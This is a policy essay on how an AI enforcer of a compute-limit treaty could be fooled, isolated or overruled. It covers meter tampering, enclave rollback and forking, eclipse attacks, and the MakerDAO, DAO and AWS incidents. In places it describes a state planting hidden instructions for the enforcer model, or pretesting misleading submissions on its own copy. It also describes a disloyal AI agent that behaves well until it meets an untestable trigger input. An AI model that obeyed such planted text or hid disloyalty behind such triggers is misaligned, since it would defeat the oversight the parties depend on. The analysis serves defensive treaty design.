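A secret site need not be enormous, because developers are learning to spread one training run across several locations. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium installation that could contribute. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one such site would take about 19 months to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations, and twenty working together without loss of efficiency would take 29 days. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that distributed training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that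 verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips rather than search for covert data centres, which may be hard to find. The chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but A would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and the method would fail if smugglers could supply A with uncounted chips.

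Even if B knew where every chip was, it would also need to know what the chips were doing. One approach is compute accounting, in which a data centre declares all its work, lets others verify the declarations, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it can account for 95% of them, the remaining 1.8 million are enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed above, which is a fortieth of the limit. But if A has 40 such centres, their combined unexplained hours are enough for a forbidden run every month. No single centre's accounts would reveal this, so the enforcer has to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country.

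Verifying the declarations is difficult too. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both states trust, which they acknowledge would be hard. Another option, which they find especially promising, is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In one of their examples, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The outside connection is fast enough to send out text from a finished model, but too slow to exchange the large volumes of numerical corrections that chips share during training. The enforcer would then have the easier task of checking whether the restriction was still in place.

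### Meters disconnected in the open

Sometimes a state doesn't hide what it is doing. In October 2003, Britain, France and Germany asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Hassan Rowhani, Iran's chief negotiator, agreed to a suspension for as long as Iran considered it necessary. According to Langner, Rowhani explained two years later that Iran had accepted the suspension only in areas where it had no technical problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had placed seals on the centrifuge cascades at Natanz. In 2006 Iran broke them and resumed production.

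The seals worked as intended, since a seal is meant to show that someone has opened something. Other governments learned from them that the suspension was over, but the seals could not make Iran continue it.

An AI enforcer could at least penalize the broken seal, but it would first have to decide how to interpret missing data. If it assumes A complied, A can escape the penalty by unplugging a cable. If it assumes a breach, A may lose its bond because of an ordinary power cut or because B sabotaged the cable.

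A compromise would give A a fixed time to restore the readings or admit inspectors. That time should depend on how much A could do while the readings are missing. With the twenty sites described above, A could complete about 7% of a forbidden training run in a 48-hour gap. That seems tolerable once, but fifteen such gaps would be enough for the whole run, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later. The treaty would therefore have to limit the total time without readings as well as the length of each interruption.

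### Accurate data and a mistaken conclusion

An AI enforcer is useful because it can deal with evidence that doesn't fit a simple formula. It might read A's descriptions of its computing work, inspectors' notes, and correspondence about a disputed reading. A writes some of that material, so A can influence the verdict without falsifying any measurement.

A could hide instructions to the model in one of these documents, as in the attacks that Li and colleagues built AEGIS to stop. More subtly, it could write a fully accurate description of the forbidden run that led the model to classify the run as something else, testing it on its own copy of the enforcer before submitting it. The copy in B's territory has the same weights, so it would probably make the same mistake and offer no protection.

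The designers could reduce this exposure by giving the model less to decide. Ordinary code can add up chip-hours and compare the total with 10²⁶, and A's wording cannot change that total. A second model, trained separately, could review the cases that do require judgment, and human inspectors could take over when the two models disagree. Each measure gives up some of the flexibility that made an AI enforcer attractive, but that is probably a good trade for a rule as numerical as a limit on training.

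### Evidence from outside the channel

Langner points out that staff at Natanz might have noticed the attack on centrifuge speed by listening. The malware could affect what the controllers reported, but not the noise the centrifuges made. It slowed a whole cascade of 164 machines from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then brought them back up. Anyone experienced in the cascade hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets.

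Arms control relies on the same idea. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellites and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to demonstrate its compliance. Satellites don't need A's permission or data lines, and they can help B see where A is building data centres and power supplies. But Harack and colleagues consider unilateral methods of limited use for learning what a state is computing. Inspectors can see more, and so can A's own engineers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it even if A has recalibrated its meters to hide it.

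Harack and colleagues consider every verification tool imperfect and recommend combining tools with different weaknesses. In the treaty, B might check the electricity readings against the inspectors' chip count, and both against satellite images of new construction. A would then have to keep several kinds of false evidence consistent with each other for months.

Neither side will trust a meter built by the other, because A will suspect B's meter of spying on its data centre and B will suspect A's of reporting whatever A wants. One way around this is for A to build ten supposedly identical meters, and for B to choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If A has rigged only one, B will find it nine times out of ten. If A has rigged two or more, at least one will be among the nine.

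This works only if taking a meter apart would reveal the trick, which is more plausible for a simple electrical instrument than for a chip with billions of components. The installed meter also remains on A's territory, so it needs a seal or an enclosure that reveals tampering. Scher and Thiergart discuss a stronger version for AI chips, in which a secure processor monitors the chip from inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects interference.

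Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres and a separate centre that both sides have verified. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they survey to need years of development, but note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Under an early treaty, B's confidence in the data would therefore depend heavily on how freely its inspectors could move around.

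### How much five meters help

Suppose that during a forbidden run, A has a 10% chance of fooling any given meter. An enforcer with one meter will miss the run 10% of the time. Now give it five meters and have it accept whatever the majority show. If A's chances with each meter are independent, the probability that it fools at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. Redundancy has made the enforcer more than ten times harder to deceive.

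That calculation understates the risk if one act can fool all the meters. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. The five meters might share a design flaw, as every Z6 III running Nikon's new software did, or send their readings through the same device. If there is a 2% chance that A has found such an act, the probability of deception becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%, and the shared weakness accounts for about 70% of that.

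More meters of the same kind would barely help. With nine, the chance of fooling a majority independently falls to about 0.09%, but the total is still about 2.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%. Keeping five meters and reducing the common-cause probability to 0.5% would lower the total to about 1.4%. B should therefore prefer five meters that differ in what they measure, who made them and how they transmit their readings over nine similar ones.

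B might ask for a stricter rule, under which a single meter showing a breach triggers the penalty. A would then have to fool all five meters, which by independent means would happen only once in 100,000 attempts, although the 2% would remain. But if each meter has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, there will be a false alarm on about 18 days a year. B would also need to corrupt only one meter to collect A's bond. It would be more sensible to let an alarm from one meter trigger an inspection and require a majority before any money moves.

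The AI model can also be a common cause. If the same model interprets all five sets of readings, an input that misleads it can make the differences between the meters irrelevant. The two states can test a meter repeatedly to estimate how often someone could fool it, but they have no comparable way to estimate the 2%, which depends on whether A has thought of a trick that B has not.

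## What if others control the infrastructure it runs on?

Even if every meter is accurate, A's copy of the enforcer sits in a building A owns and runs on electricity A supplies. Trusted hardware can't make the host (whoever physically holds and powers the machine) keep the program running, and it can't control what reaches the machine from outside.

### What a running enforcer needs

| Need | Who could withhold or distort it | What the enforcer could detect |
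|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A's government or grid operator, or a saboteur | Nothing while it is off; afterwards, a gap, if it has a trustworthy clock |
| Cooling | A's building staff | Rising temperatures and slower processors, until the machine shuts down |
| Replacement chips | A's customs officers, the manufacturer or the manufacturer's government | Failed parts and shrinking reserves, often months ahead |
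| Network | A, telephone companies, or anyone who can reach a cable | Missing messages, but not why they are missing |
| Clock | A, or whoever runs the time service | Disagreement between clocks, if it can consult more than one |
| Storage | A | Altered records, if it has signed them, but perhaps not a complete set of old ones |
| Signing keys | A, by destroying the hardware that holds them, or the body that certifies them, by refusing renewal | A missing key or an expired certificate, but perhaps not that others have stopped accepting its signature |
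| Recognition of its decisions | The bond's keeper, courts and other governments | Nothing directly; it would need separate evidence that the money had moved |

Losing one of these completely is usually less of a problem than having it distorted, because B will notice when the next verdict fails to arrive. With a distortion, the verdicts may keep arriving on time. Suppose the treaty gives A 48 hours to repair a failed meter. If the enforcer relies on a clock that A controls and A runs it at half speed, A gets 96 hours. Signed time messages from B would help, because A can delay them but can't forge them. The enforcer's clock could then lag only by as long as A had delayed the latest message.

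### Isolation from honest peers

Bitcoin is a payment ledger that thousands of computers, called nodes, maintain together. A node learns about new payments only from the nodes it is connected to. In *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network*, Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015) showed that someone who controls enough internet addresses can take over all of a node's connections, which they called an eclipse attack. The node's software is unaltered and, as *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) points out, still rejects any invalid payment. But it may accept a branch of the ledger that the rest of the network isn't using.

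For example, a car dealer might wait until several new pages of the ledger confirm a customer's payment. If the customer has isolated the dealer's node and can supply valid pages, the dealer will see a confirmed payment and hand over the keys. But on the ledger everyone else uses, the customer has sent the same coins to a different address. Heilman and colleagues experimented with live nodes and proposed countermeasures that make the attack harder but don't rule it out.

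A controls the cable into the building, so it could isolate the enforcer without needing thousands of internet addresses. Encryption and signatures would stop A from forging messages from B's copy or the inspectors, but A could still discard genuine ones. It could let routine messages through while blocking an inspector's report of a hidden data centre. If the senders number their messages, a copy that receives 417 and 419 can tell that 418 is missing. If they also transmit at fixed times, the enforcer can detect that all messages have stopped arriving, but it can't tell whether A cut the line, B cut it, or a ship's anchor broke it.

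### Old records and second copies

An enclave usually keeps its long-term records on the host's disk in encrypted form. The host can't read or edit them, but it can copy the file and restore the old copy later. Suppose A copies the file on Monday and the enforcer records a breach on Tuesday. A then cuts the power, restores Monday's file and restarts the machine. The program still has the agreed hash and the records are genuine, but the breach is missing from them. This is called a rollback attack. A could also use it to erase a running total, such as the number of hours its meters have been disconnected this year.

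A could also start two copies of the program from the same file. It could give one the real meter readings, withhold the incriminating ones from the other, and forward whichever verdict it prefers. This is a forking attack, and both copies would pass attestation.

Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) identified both attacks as a gap in how trusted hardware protects saved data, in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's support forum, a programmer posting as Sam5 asked whether Intel's technology could resist a rollback. An Intel employee replied that the processor doesn't protect against this directly, but that programs could use a separate counter and a trusted clock. The counter can only go up, and the program raises it whenever it saves its records. The program writes the new number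 into the file and later refuses any file with a lower number.

A counter inside A's machine is exposed to the same physical attacks as the signing keys. Brandenburger and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on the program's users, who are outside the machine. They keep a collective memory of the program's history, so they can detect when it has returned to an earlier state. In the treaty, each verdict could include a hash of the one before it, and B would keep the latest. If A rolled its copy back from verdict 300 to verdict 290, the next verdict B received would not contain the hash of verdict 300.

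Another design spreads the counter over several machines, so that A would have to roll back most of them at once. Both designs make the enforcer depend more on the network. A copy that must check with other machines before relying on its own records can't safely resume work while A has isolated it. The designs therefore reduce the risk that the enforcer acts on outdated records, but increase the risk that A can stop it from acting at all.

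### Delay at the decisive moment

Sometimes a late message is enough to cause a failure. MakerDAO runs a lending system on Ethereum, a blockchain that can execute programs as well as record payments. Borrowers lock up collateral such as ether, Ethereum's currency, and receive Dai, a currency designed to stay close to one dollar. If the collateral loses too much value, the program auctions it to repay the loan. Automated bidders called keepers are supposed to compete for it.

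On 12 March 2020, ether fell 43% in a day, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. So many people tried to trade at once that transactions queued and fees rose steeply. Updates to MakerDAO's price feed were stuck in the same queue, and at one point the feed showed $166 when the market price was about $130. The delay gave some borrowers time to rescue their loans. When the feed caught up, its price fell more than 20% in one step, and many loans went to auction together.

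MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) recounts that four keepers were active. One had technical trouble because of the congestion, another ran out of Dai, and two began bidding practically nothing. According to an analysis quoted by ForkLog, such "zero bids" won 1,462 of 3,994 auctions and took collateral worth $8.32 million in about 12 hours. The auction program treated the absence of a higher bid as evidence that nobody would pay more, but higher bids were waiting in the queue or potential bidders had no money to hand.

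The auctions left the system about 5.4 million Dai short. MakerDAO covered this by creating and selling 20,980 of its own tokens, diluting existing holders' stakes. Borrowers whose collateral sold for nothing lost all of it, and Glassnode put the largest single loss at around 35,000 ether. MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether anyone had planned the zero bids.

MakerDAO soon lengthened its auctions and later replaced them. *StableSims* (2022) describes the new design, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. A bidder can no longer win with a near-zero opening offer when congestion keeps others from bidding. Bidders can also borrow the purchase money within the same transaction, so they no longer need a reserve of Dai.

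Under a treaty, A could create the congestion itself. Suppose A may withdraw its bond when the agreement expires at midnight, and the enforcer detects a breach at 11 p.m. Delaying the order by two hours would let A keep the whole bond. The drafters could prevent this by keeping the bond locked for some months after expiry and having the date of the breach determine whether A forfeits it, regardless of when the order arrives. They should look for similar weaknesses wherever the treaty sets a deadline, especially if it treats a missing reply as consent.

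### Many services, one supplier

A could run a backup to guard against accidents, but backups, like meters, are vulnerable to common-cause failure. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other organisations, interrupted otherwise largely unrelated services, including Signal, a messaging service, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025). Saudi Gazette's *Amazon services showing 'signs of recovery'* (2025) listed two British banks, the National Rail service and the United Kingdom's tax authority among those affected. Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025) called the outage the largest internet disruption since a failure at the security company CrowdStrike the year before.

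Stale information caused the outage, and no attacker was involved. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other computers find through an entry in the internet's address system. One program wrote plans for updating these entries, and three others, in separate locations, applied them. One of the three became unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, another program had applied a much newer plan. The slow program overwrote the new plan with the old one. The faster program then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the entry empty.

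AWS had built the three programs to operate "redundantly and fully independently", but they all updated the same entry, and the fault left none of them able to repair it, so engineers had to step in. The address was working again in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. Thousands of machines had to renew their registration with a management system, so many at once that renewals expired before the system could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this.

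For over an hour, some users of a data-analysis service in every AWS region were also unable to run queries, because a defect made the service consult an identity system in Virginia. AWS's customer support centre switched to a backup region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users because one component returned wrong answers. Its designers had prepared for that component to fail, but not to return wrong answers.

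The two copies of the enforcer might be in different countries and on different power grids and still share a time service, a body that certifies their keys, or a type of chip that only one company makes. Rival states have some protection because they already avoid depending on each other, but they would have difficulty with repairs. AWS recovered because its engineers could override their own automatic systems. If A and B had built the enforcer so that neither could interfere with it, they would need to agree in advance on how to let engineers in together.

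### How to treat silence

When A's copy of the enforcer stops communicating, B's copy must either carry on as before or respond in some way. Suppose the treaty counts lost contact as a breach by the state that hosts the silent copy. If each of the two sites has a 2% chance a year of an innocent outage, and the outages are independent, the chance of at least one false penalty within 20 years is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If a cable between the copies broke, each copy would lose contact with the other and penalise the other's host state.

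The AWS outage included a small version of this mistake. An automatic system tests the machines that handle customers' traffic and withdraws any that fail. During the outage it tested machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy ones failed, went out of service, passed the next test and came back. This switching overloaded the testing system, which then withdrew even more capacity until engineers turned the automatic withdrawals off.

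If silence is excused, A could escape a penalty by cutting the line, just as it could by unplugging a meter. The simplest compromise is again a grace period, like the one for missing readings. If only one innocent outage in ten lasts longer than three days, excusing shorter outages cuts the 20-year chance of a false penalty from 55% to about 8%. The cap on total time without readings would have to cover these silences too, and B should keep the count, because A could slow its own machine's clock or roll back its records.

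After the outage, Amazon Web Services said it would limit how much capacity failed tests could remove from service. A treaty could similarly make A forfeit its bond gradually, but not too slowly. The twenty hidden sites in the earlier example needed 29 days for a forbidden run, so if 29 days of silence cost only a quarter of the bond, A would gladly pay it. The forfeit could instead start on the fourth day and rise evenly until A had lost the whole bond on day 29. A ten-day outage after an earthquake would then cost A about 27% of the bond. That is harsh on an innocent state, but A could get some of the money back by letting inspectors confirm the cause.

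Backup sites protect A from accidents and make silence stronger evidence that A cut contact deliberately. Suppose the chance that A will do so in a given year is 1%. With one site and a 2% chance of an innocent outage, the probability that a silence is deliberate is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or about one third. If A adds a backup that fails independently and equally often, both sites will fail innocently in the same year only 0.04% of the time, so the probability that a silence from both is deliberate rises to about 96%. B could then justify a much shorter grace period. But if a shared fault takes out both sites in another 0.5% of years, that probability drops to about 65%, and B can no longer be confident that the silence was deliberate.

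The backup would still be under A's control, so A could switch off both sites. Joint custody addresses this by putting some of the machinery out of A's reach. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, though they intend it for checking compliance, not imposing penalties. Suppose a third state, C, also hosts a copy, and the designers divide the signing key so that issuing an order takes any two copies. If A disconnects its copy, the other two can still issue orders. An accident at one site can't trigger a penalty or prevent one. If each site has a 2% yearly chance of an outage, the chance that two or more suffer one in the same year is about 0.12%, or 2.3% over 20 years. The enforcer would stop only if those outages overlapped.

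A still has reason to hesitate over joint custody. If B and C each broke into the machine they hosted, they could order the transfer of A's bond even if A had kept its commitments. A would accept C only if it believed that B could not buy or pressure C's government. Joint custody also leaves the meters on A's territory, so A could still cut off data to all three copies.

### When others refuse the outcome

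An enforcer that stays connected still depends on other people to treat its decisions as final. The best-known test of this was The DAO, a 2016 investment fund on Ethereum that had no managers. More than 11,000 people put in over $150 million and were to choose investments by vote. According to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, investors agreed that the fund's code set its terms and overrode any explanation on its website.

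On 17 June, someone began to drain the fund. Members could leave by calling a "split" function that paid out their share. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, explained that day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker called the function again from inside the first call, and so collected the same ether many times. He stressed that the fault was in The DAO and that Ethereum itself was safe. The AI Incident Database records that the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund's holdings. That ether was then worth more than $50 million.

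The code that the attacker exploited also kept the ether in an offshoot of the fund for about 27 days. Developers proposed changing Ethereum's software to freeze the ether, then abandoned that plan. Support grew for a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would move it back. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make the choice. A community vote would set the default option in the Foundation's software. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that the vote was 87.28% in favour of the fork.

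The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that it had moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's members could reclaim their money. The total included ether that friendly hackers had removed for safekeeping. About 85% of miners, the operators whose computers add new pages to the ledger, followed the new version. A minority continued the old one under the name Ethereum Classic. Buterin (2016) pointed out in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers.

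The founding declaration of Ethereum Classic treats the fork as a broken commitment. Ethereum had advertised applications that would run exactly as programmed, without interference, and its leaders interfered once they disliked a result. The declaration also objects that they had called the vote unofficial until the day before they relied on it. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) gives this complaint some support. It describes the fork as an emergency intervention that a fairly small group of influential people coordinated and the wider community ratified by adopting it.

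Others regard it as a legitimate correction. The attacker may have followed the code, but *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) notes that taking the money is widely seen as theft. The members had meant to fund new ventures, and nobody had to join the new ledger. According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, the episode helped establish Ethereum's "social layer", the participants who decide together what the network is for. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro told The Block that it was a defining moment that solidified the community.

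On either reading, the program's output took effect only where people continued to accept it. The old software kept running correctly on Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether, and it would have passed a hash check there. Most miners and the Foundation had moved to a ledger where the theft had been reversed.

Reversing The DAO's outcome took weeks of public argument and the cooperation of thousands of people, but the bank that holds the bond, or the government that regulates the bank, might reverse an enforcer's verdict just by refusing to honor it. The DAO's history suggests that a refusal is most likely when a verdict follows the rules but strikes most people as outrageous, as it would if A lost its whole bond because of an earthquake. Lenient treatment of outages that aren't A's fault would therefore help B as well as A, because the bank would be less likely to get used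 to refusing.

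## Can it still carry out the penalty?

Judging a breach and imposing the penalty are separate tasks. A court that rules against a debtor still needs someone to take the money from the debtor's account. In the treaty between A and B, the enforcer's final output is a signed order to transfer A's bond, and B can verify that the agreed program produced it. But A loses only what the enforcer, or someone who obeys it, can take away at that moment.

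### Four ways to make a state pay

Forfeiting a bond is only one possible penalty. The enforcer might instead shut down A's AI chips, stop providing something A needs, or use force. A could try to escape any of these penalties, and each would also give someone a reason to seize the enforcer.

| Means | How A could block it | How A could insure against it | How A could outgrow it | What a captor would gain |
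|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeiting a deposit | Persuade the keeper or a court to hold on to the money | Get an ally to promise repayment, or confiscate B's property at home | Become so rich that the sum hardly matters | The deposit |
| Disabling equipment | Remove or isolate the part that receives the shutdown command | Hide spare chips | Make chips without that part, or learn to train with fewer chips | The ability to switch off a rival's data centres |
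| Withholding a service | Find another supplier | Stockpile before the breach | Learn to provide the service at home | The ability to charge whatever users will pay |
| Using force | Build defences or strike first | Bury and disperse the likely targets | Build a larger force | An army |

Withholding a service is the only one of the four penalties that doesn't require the enforcer to get an order through. The other three can fail if congestion or disconnection, as in the earlier examples, keeps an order from arriving in time. Suppose every chip in A's declared data centres stops working unless it receives a new permit from the enforcer each month. Cutting the cable would block the permits too, so the chips would stop working when their current permits expired. But a permit system would also punish A for an innocent outage, and A could issue its own permits if it stole the enforcer's signing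 key.

Disabling equipment can deprive A of what it cheated to get, but only if the enforcer acts early enough. If the enforcer disables the chips on day 10 of a 29-day training run, A has only a partly trained model. After day 29, A has a finished model that it can copy to other machines, and disabling the original chips won't take it away.

### When cheating starts to pay

A will keep the agreement if the penalty it expects is larger than its gain from a breach:

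d × e × L > G

Here d is the chance that the enforcer detects the breach, e is the chance that it then succeeds in imposing the penalty, L is the loss the penalty would inflict and G is A's gain from the breach. A meter fed false inputs lowers d, while a severed cable or a bank that refuses the order lowers e. The formula assumes that A cares only about the average outcome and would keep its gain even if punished. Deterrence depends on A's own estimate of each number.

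Suppose d and e are both 0.9 and the bond is worth 100. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81. If A would gain only 20 by cheating, the bond deters it. But if that gain grows by 30% a year as AI becomes more useful, it will be about 74 after five years and 97 after six. It will exceed the expected penalty during the sixth year, even though the enforcer's code hasn't changed.

Raising both d and e to 1 would increase the expected penalty to 100 but postpone this by only about ten months. Doubling the bond would postpone it by more than two and a half years. To deter A for twenty years, the original bond would have to be about 4,700, which is 47 times as large and probably more than A could afford at the start.

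Insurance makes the problem worse. If an ally secretly promises to repay 60% of any forfeited bond, A's real loss is 40 and its expected penalty is 32.4. The gain exceeds that penalty in the second year.

The treaty could instead require A to add to its bond every year. If the bond is five times the gain from cheating when A makes each payment, A would profit from cheating only if that gain more than quadrupled before the next payment. Steady growth of 30% would not be enough, but a sudden breakthrough could be. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out, when discussing private contracts, that escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. The same applies to a state whose wealth and opportunities are about to grow a thousandfold.

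Powell blamed this kind of rapid shift in power for broken bargains. If B expects the bond to stop deterring A in year six, B has a reason to prepare for a breach, or even to attack, well before then.

The enforcer may also weaken as A grows stronger. If e falls by 10% each year while the gain grows by 30%, cheating becomes worthwhile in the fourth year. In the extreme case, a breach would give A a decisive advantage and reduce e to almost nothing.

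A penalty that also takes away the gain deters cheating for longer. A then keeps G only if it escapes punishment, so the condition becomes d × e × L > (1 − d × e) × G. With the original figures, cheating would become worthwhile only once the gain exceeded about 426, which would not happen until the twelfth year. So B has good reason to want a shutdown that interrupts a forbidden run as well as a bond that punishes it.

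### The Soviet Perimeter system

A victim can't impose a penalty if the breach destroys its ability to act. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, because an American first strike might have killed everyone with the authority to order nuclear retaliation.

Leskelä writes only that the Soviet Union "presumably" built systems that sensor readings alone could trigger. Much of the public evidence comes from the recollections of people who worked on Perimeter. They broadly agree that it was meant to get launch orders to the surviving missiles, using special rockets that would broadcast the orders in flight.

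The main dispute is over how much Perimeter could do without people. Some accounts describe it as fully automatic, but Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system, said that a small crew in a bunker had to make the final decision. By his account, the leadership first had to activate the system, which then looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still contact the General Staff.

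Leskelä notes that the Soviet government told outsiders little about Perimeter, and she calls that decision inexplicable. If American planners didn't know about the system, it couldn't raise their estimate of e, however likely it was to work. Secrecy would make more sense if Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, as Yarynich suggested, because they could then wait out an ambiguous warning without fearing they would lose the chance to retaliate.

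An AI enforcer has to deter the states it governs, so they must know what it can do. But if A learns exactly how the enforcer would disable A's chips, it also learns which part to remove.

### Russia's immobilised reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and others froze roughly €300 billion of Russian assets, mostly central bank reserves. About two-thirds are in Europe, according to Euronext, mostly at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities and cash for other institutions. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet.

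The case gives some idea of how a financial penalty against a powerful state depends on custodians, courts and governments, although Russia had not pledged this money as a bond and no automatic system froze it.

At first, the EU had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so a single member government could have ended it. If each vote had a 2% chance of failing, the freeze would have had only a 67% chance of lasting ten years. In December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that keeps the central bank's assets frozen without these votes, even if the other sanctions end (Mayer Brown, 2025).

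That made the penalty depend less on politics and more on the regulation's legal basis, an article of the EU treaties that permits emergency economic measures. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the EU exceeded its powers because the freeze mainly serves foreign policy. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Interfax (2026).

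Freezing the assets is also different from confiscating them. The EU uses some of the profits they generate to support Ukraine. Euroclear's *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) reports that the assets earned €1.1 billion in interest that quarter and that Euroclear set aside €744 million for this contribution. But when EU leaders tried in December 2025 to agree on using the assets themselves, Belgium's prime minister objected to the legal and financial risks, and the EU borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine instead. The EU reserves the right to repay that loan from the assets, according to Belga's *Euroclear sues Russian Central Bank in Brussels court*.

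Russia has tried to recover its loss from the custodian, Euroclear. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank about €200 billion, and a higher court rejected Euroclear's latest appeal on 22 October, according to Anews' *Russian court rejects Euroclear appeal over $250 billion frozen-assets ruling* (2026). The ruling does not lift the EU's freeze, and Euroclear denies that Russian courts have jurisdiction over it. It has sued in Belgium to block enforcement, according to Landauro's *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*. But the central bank could still pursue Euroclear's property in countries friendlier to Russia, and Euronext names China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan as possibilities. If it succeeded there, Russia would recover its loss at Euroclear's expense.

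By late November 2026 the assets were still frozen, and the EU had not agreed to spend them. Euroclear told the European Parliament on 19 November that no proposal adequately explained how member states would absorb the risk, and warned that investors were questioning whether property was safe in Europe (Kyiv Independent, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*). The EU's ambassador to Ukraine had said that including the assets in talks on the next long-term budget would make those talks impossible (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The European Commission proposed another €45 billion loan instead, but a summit on 27 November ended without agreement on that either. Leaders were to return to it in December (The Straits Times, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks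 stall*).

Russia's invasion was obvious and the freeze on Russian assets took effect, but the war has continued. Russia's government may not have expected other countries to freeze so much, so this doesn't prove that the loss was too small to deter it. A treaty could remove that uncertainty by stating the penalty in advance. If A had agreed beforehand to forfeit its bond, the keeper could also transfer it with less risk of alarming other customers. The keeper would still need to have little property within reach of A's courts.

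### An enforcer nobody could overthrow

An enforcer that depends on custodians and courts is vulnerable to all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that a sufficiently powerful institution could do without such help, and that nobody would be able to overthrow it. Their argument applies to an institution that meets three conditions:

- It has uncontested military and economic dominance.
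- It can produce any number of AI agents that remain loyal to its goals.
- It tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

Loyal AI agents would do all the essential work, from producing energy to commanding the military, so people could not weaken the institution by refusing to cooperate. Opponents would have to do something harmful, and the institution could have enough agents to watch every person individually. According to the paper, computing hardware probably at least as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022, and the price should fall.

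According to the paper, such extreme surveillance would probably be unnecessary. It might be enough to stop others from acquiring very destructive weapons or founding rival settlements in space. The institution could also keep copies of everything important around the world, so that no one could destroy the institution without causing worldwide destruction.

Such an enforcer would largely solve the problem of growing gains, because it could prevent A from becoming strong enough to profit from a breach. It also would not need a bank to obey its orders. According to the paper, alien civilisations are an exception because they might be just as powerful as the enforcer, but humanity probably won't encounter one for billions of years.

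Its main uncertainty about outside threats is whether a cyberattack could cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised, even though a more decentralised world could withstand the same attack. Many copies of the enforcer would offer little protection if they all shared a security flaw.

The loyalty condition is difficult too. The institution could test its agents in simulations, but some inputs are easy to recognise and practically impossible for the testers to produce, such as the factors of a sufficiently large number. A disloyal agent could behave well until it saw one. The paper suggests supervising agents whenever they encounter such an input, and examining their internal computations. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually make its AI systems highly transparent.

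Even if all of this worked, the argument covers only the period after the institution has become dominant. A and B would first have to give it more military and economic power than either of them kept. During that transfer, A could hold back some of its forces and use them before the institution was strong enough to stop A.

### Too weak to obey or worth capturing

State A can defy an enforcer that can't overpower it once the gain is large enough. But an enforcer that can overpower both states would let whoever captures it rule them both. Forethought proposes joint design to prevent capture, since the bribes and threats that might sway a human commander would not work on an AI system whose only goal was to uphold the treaty.

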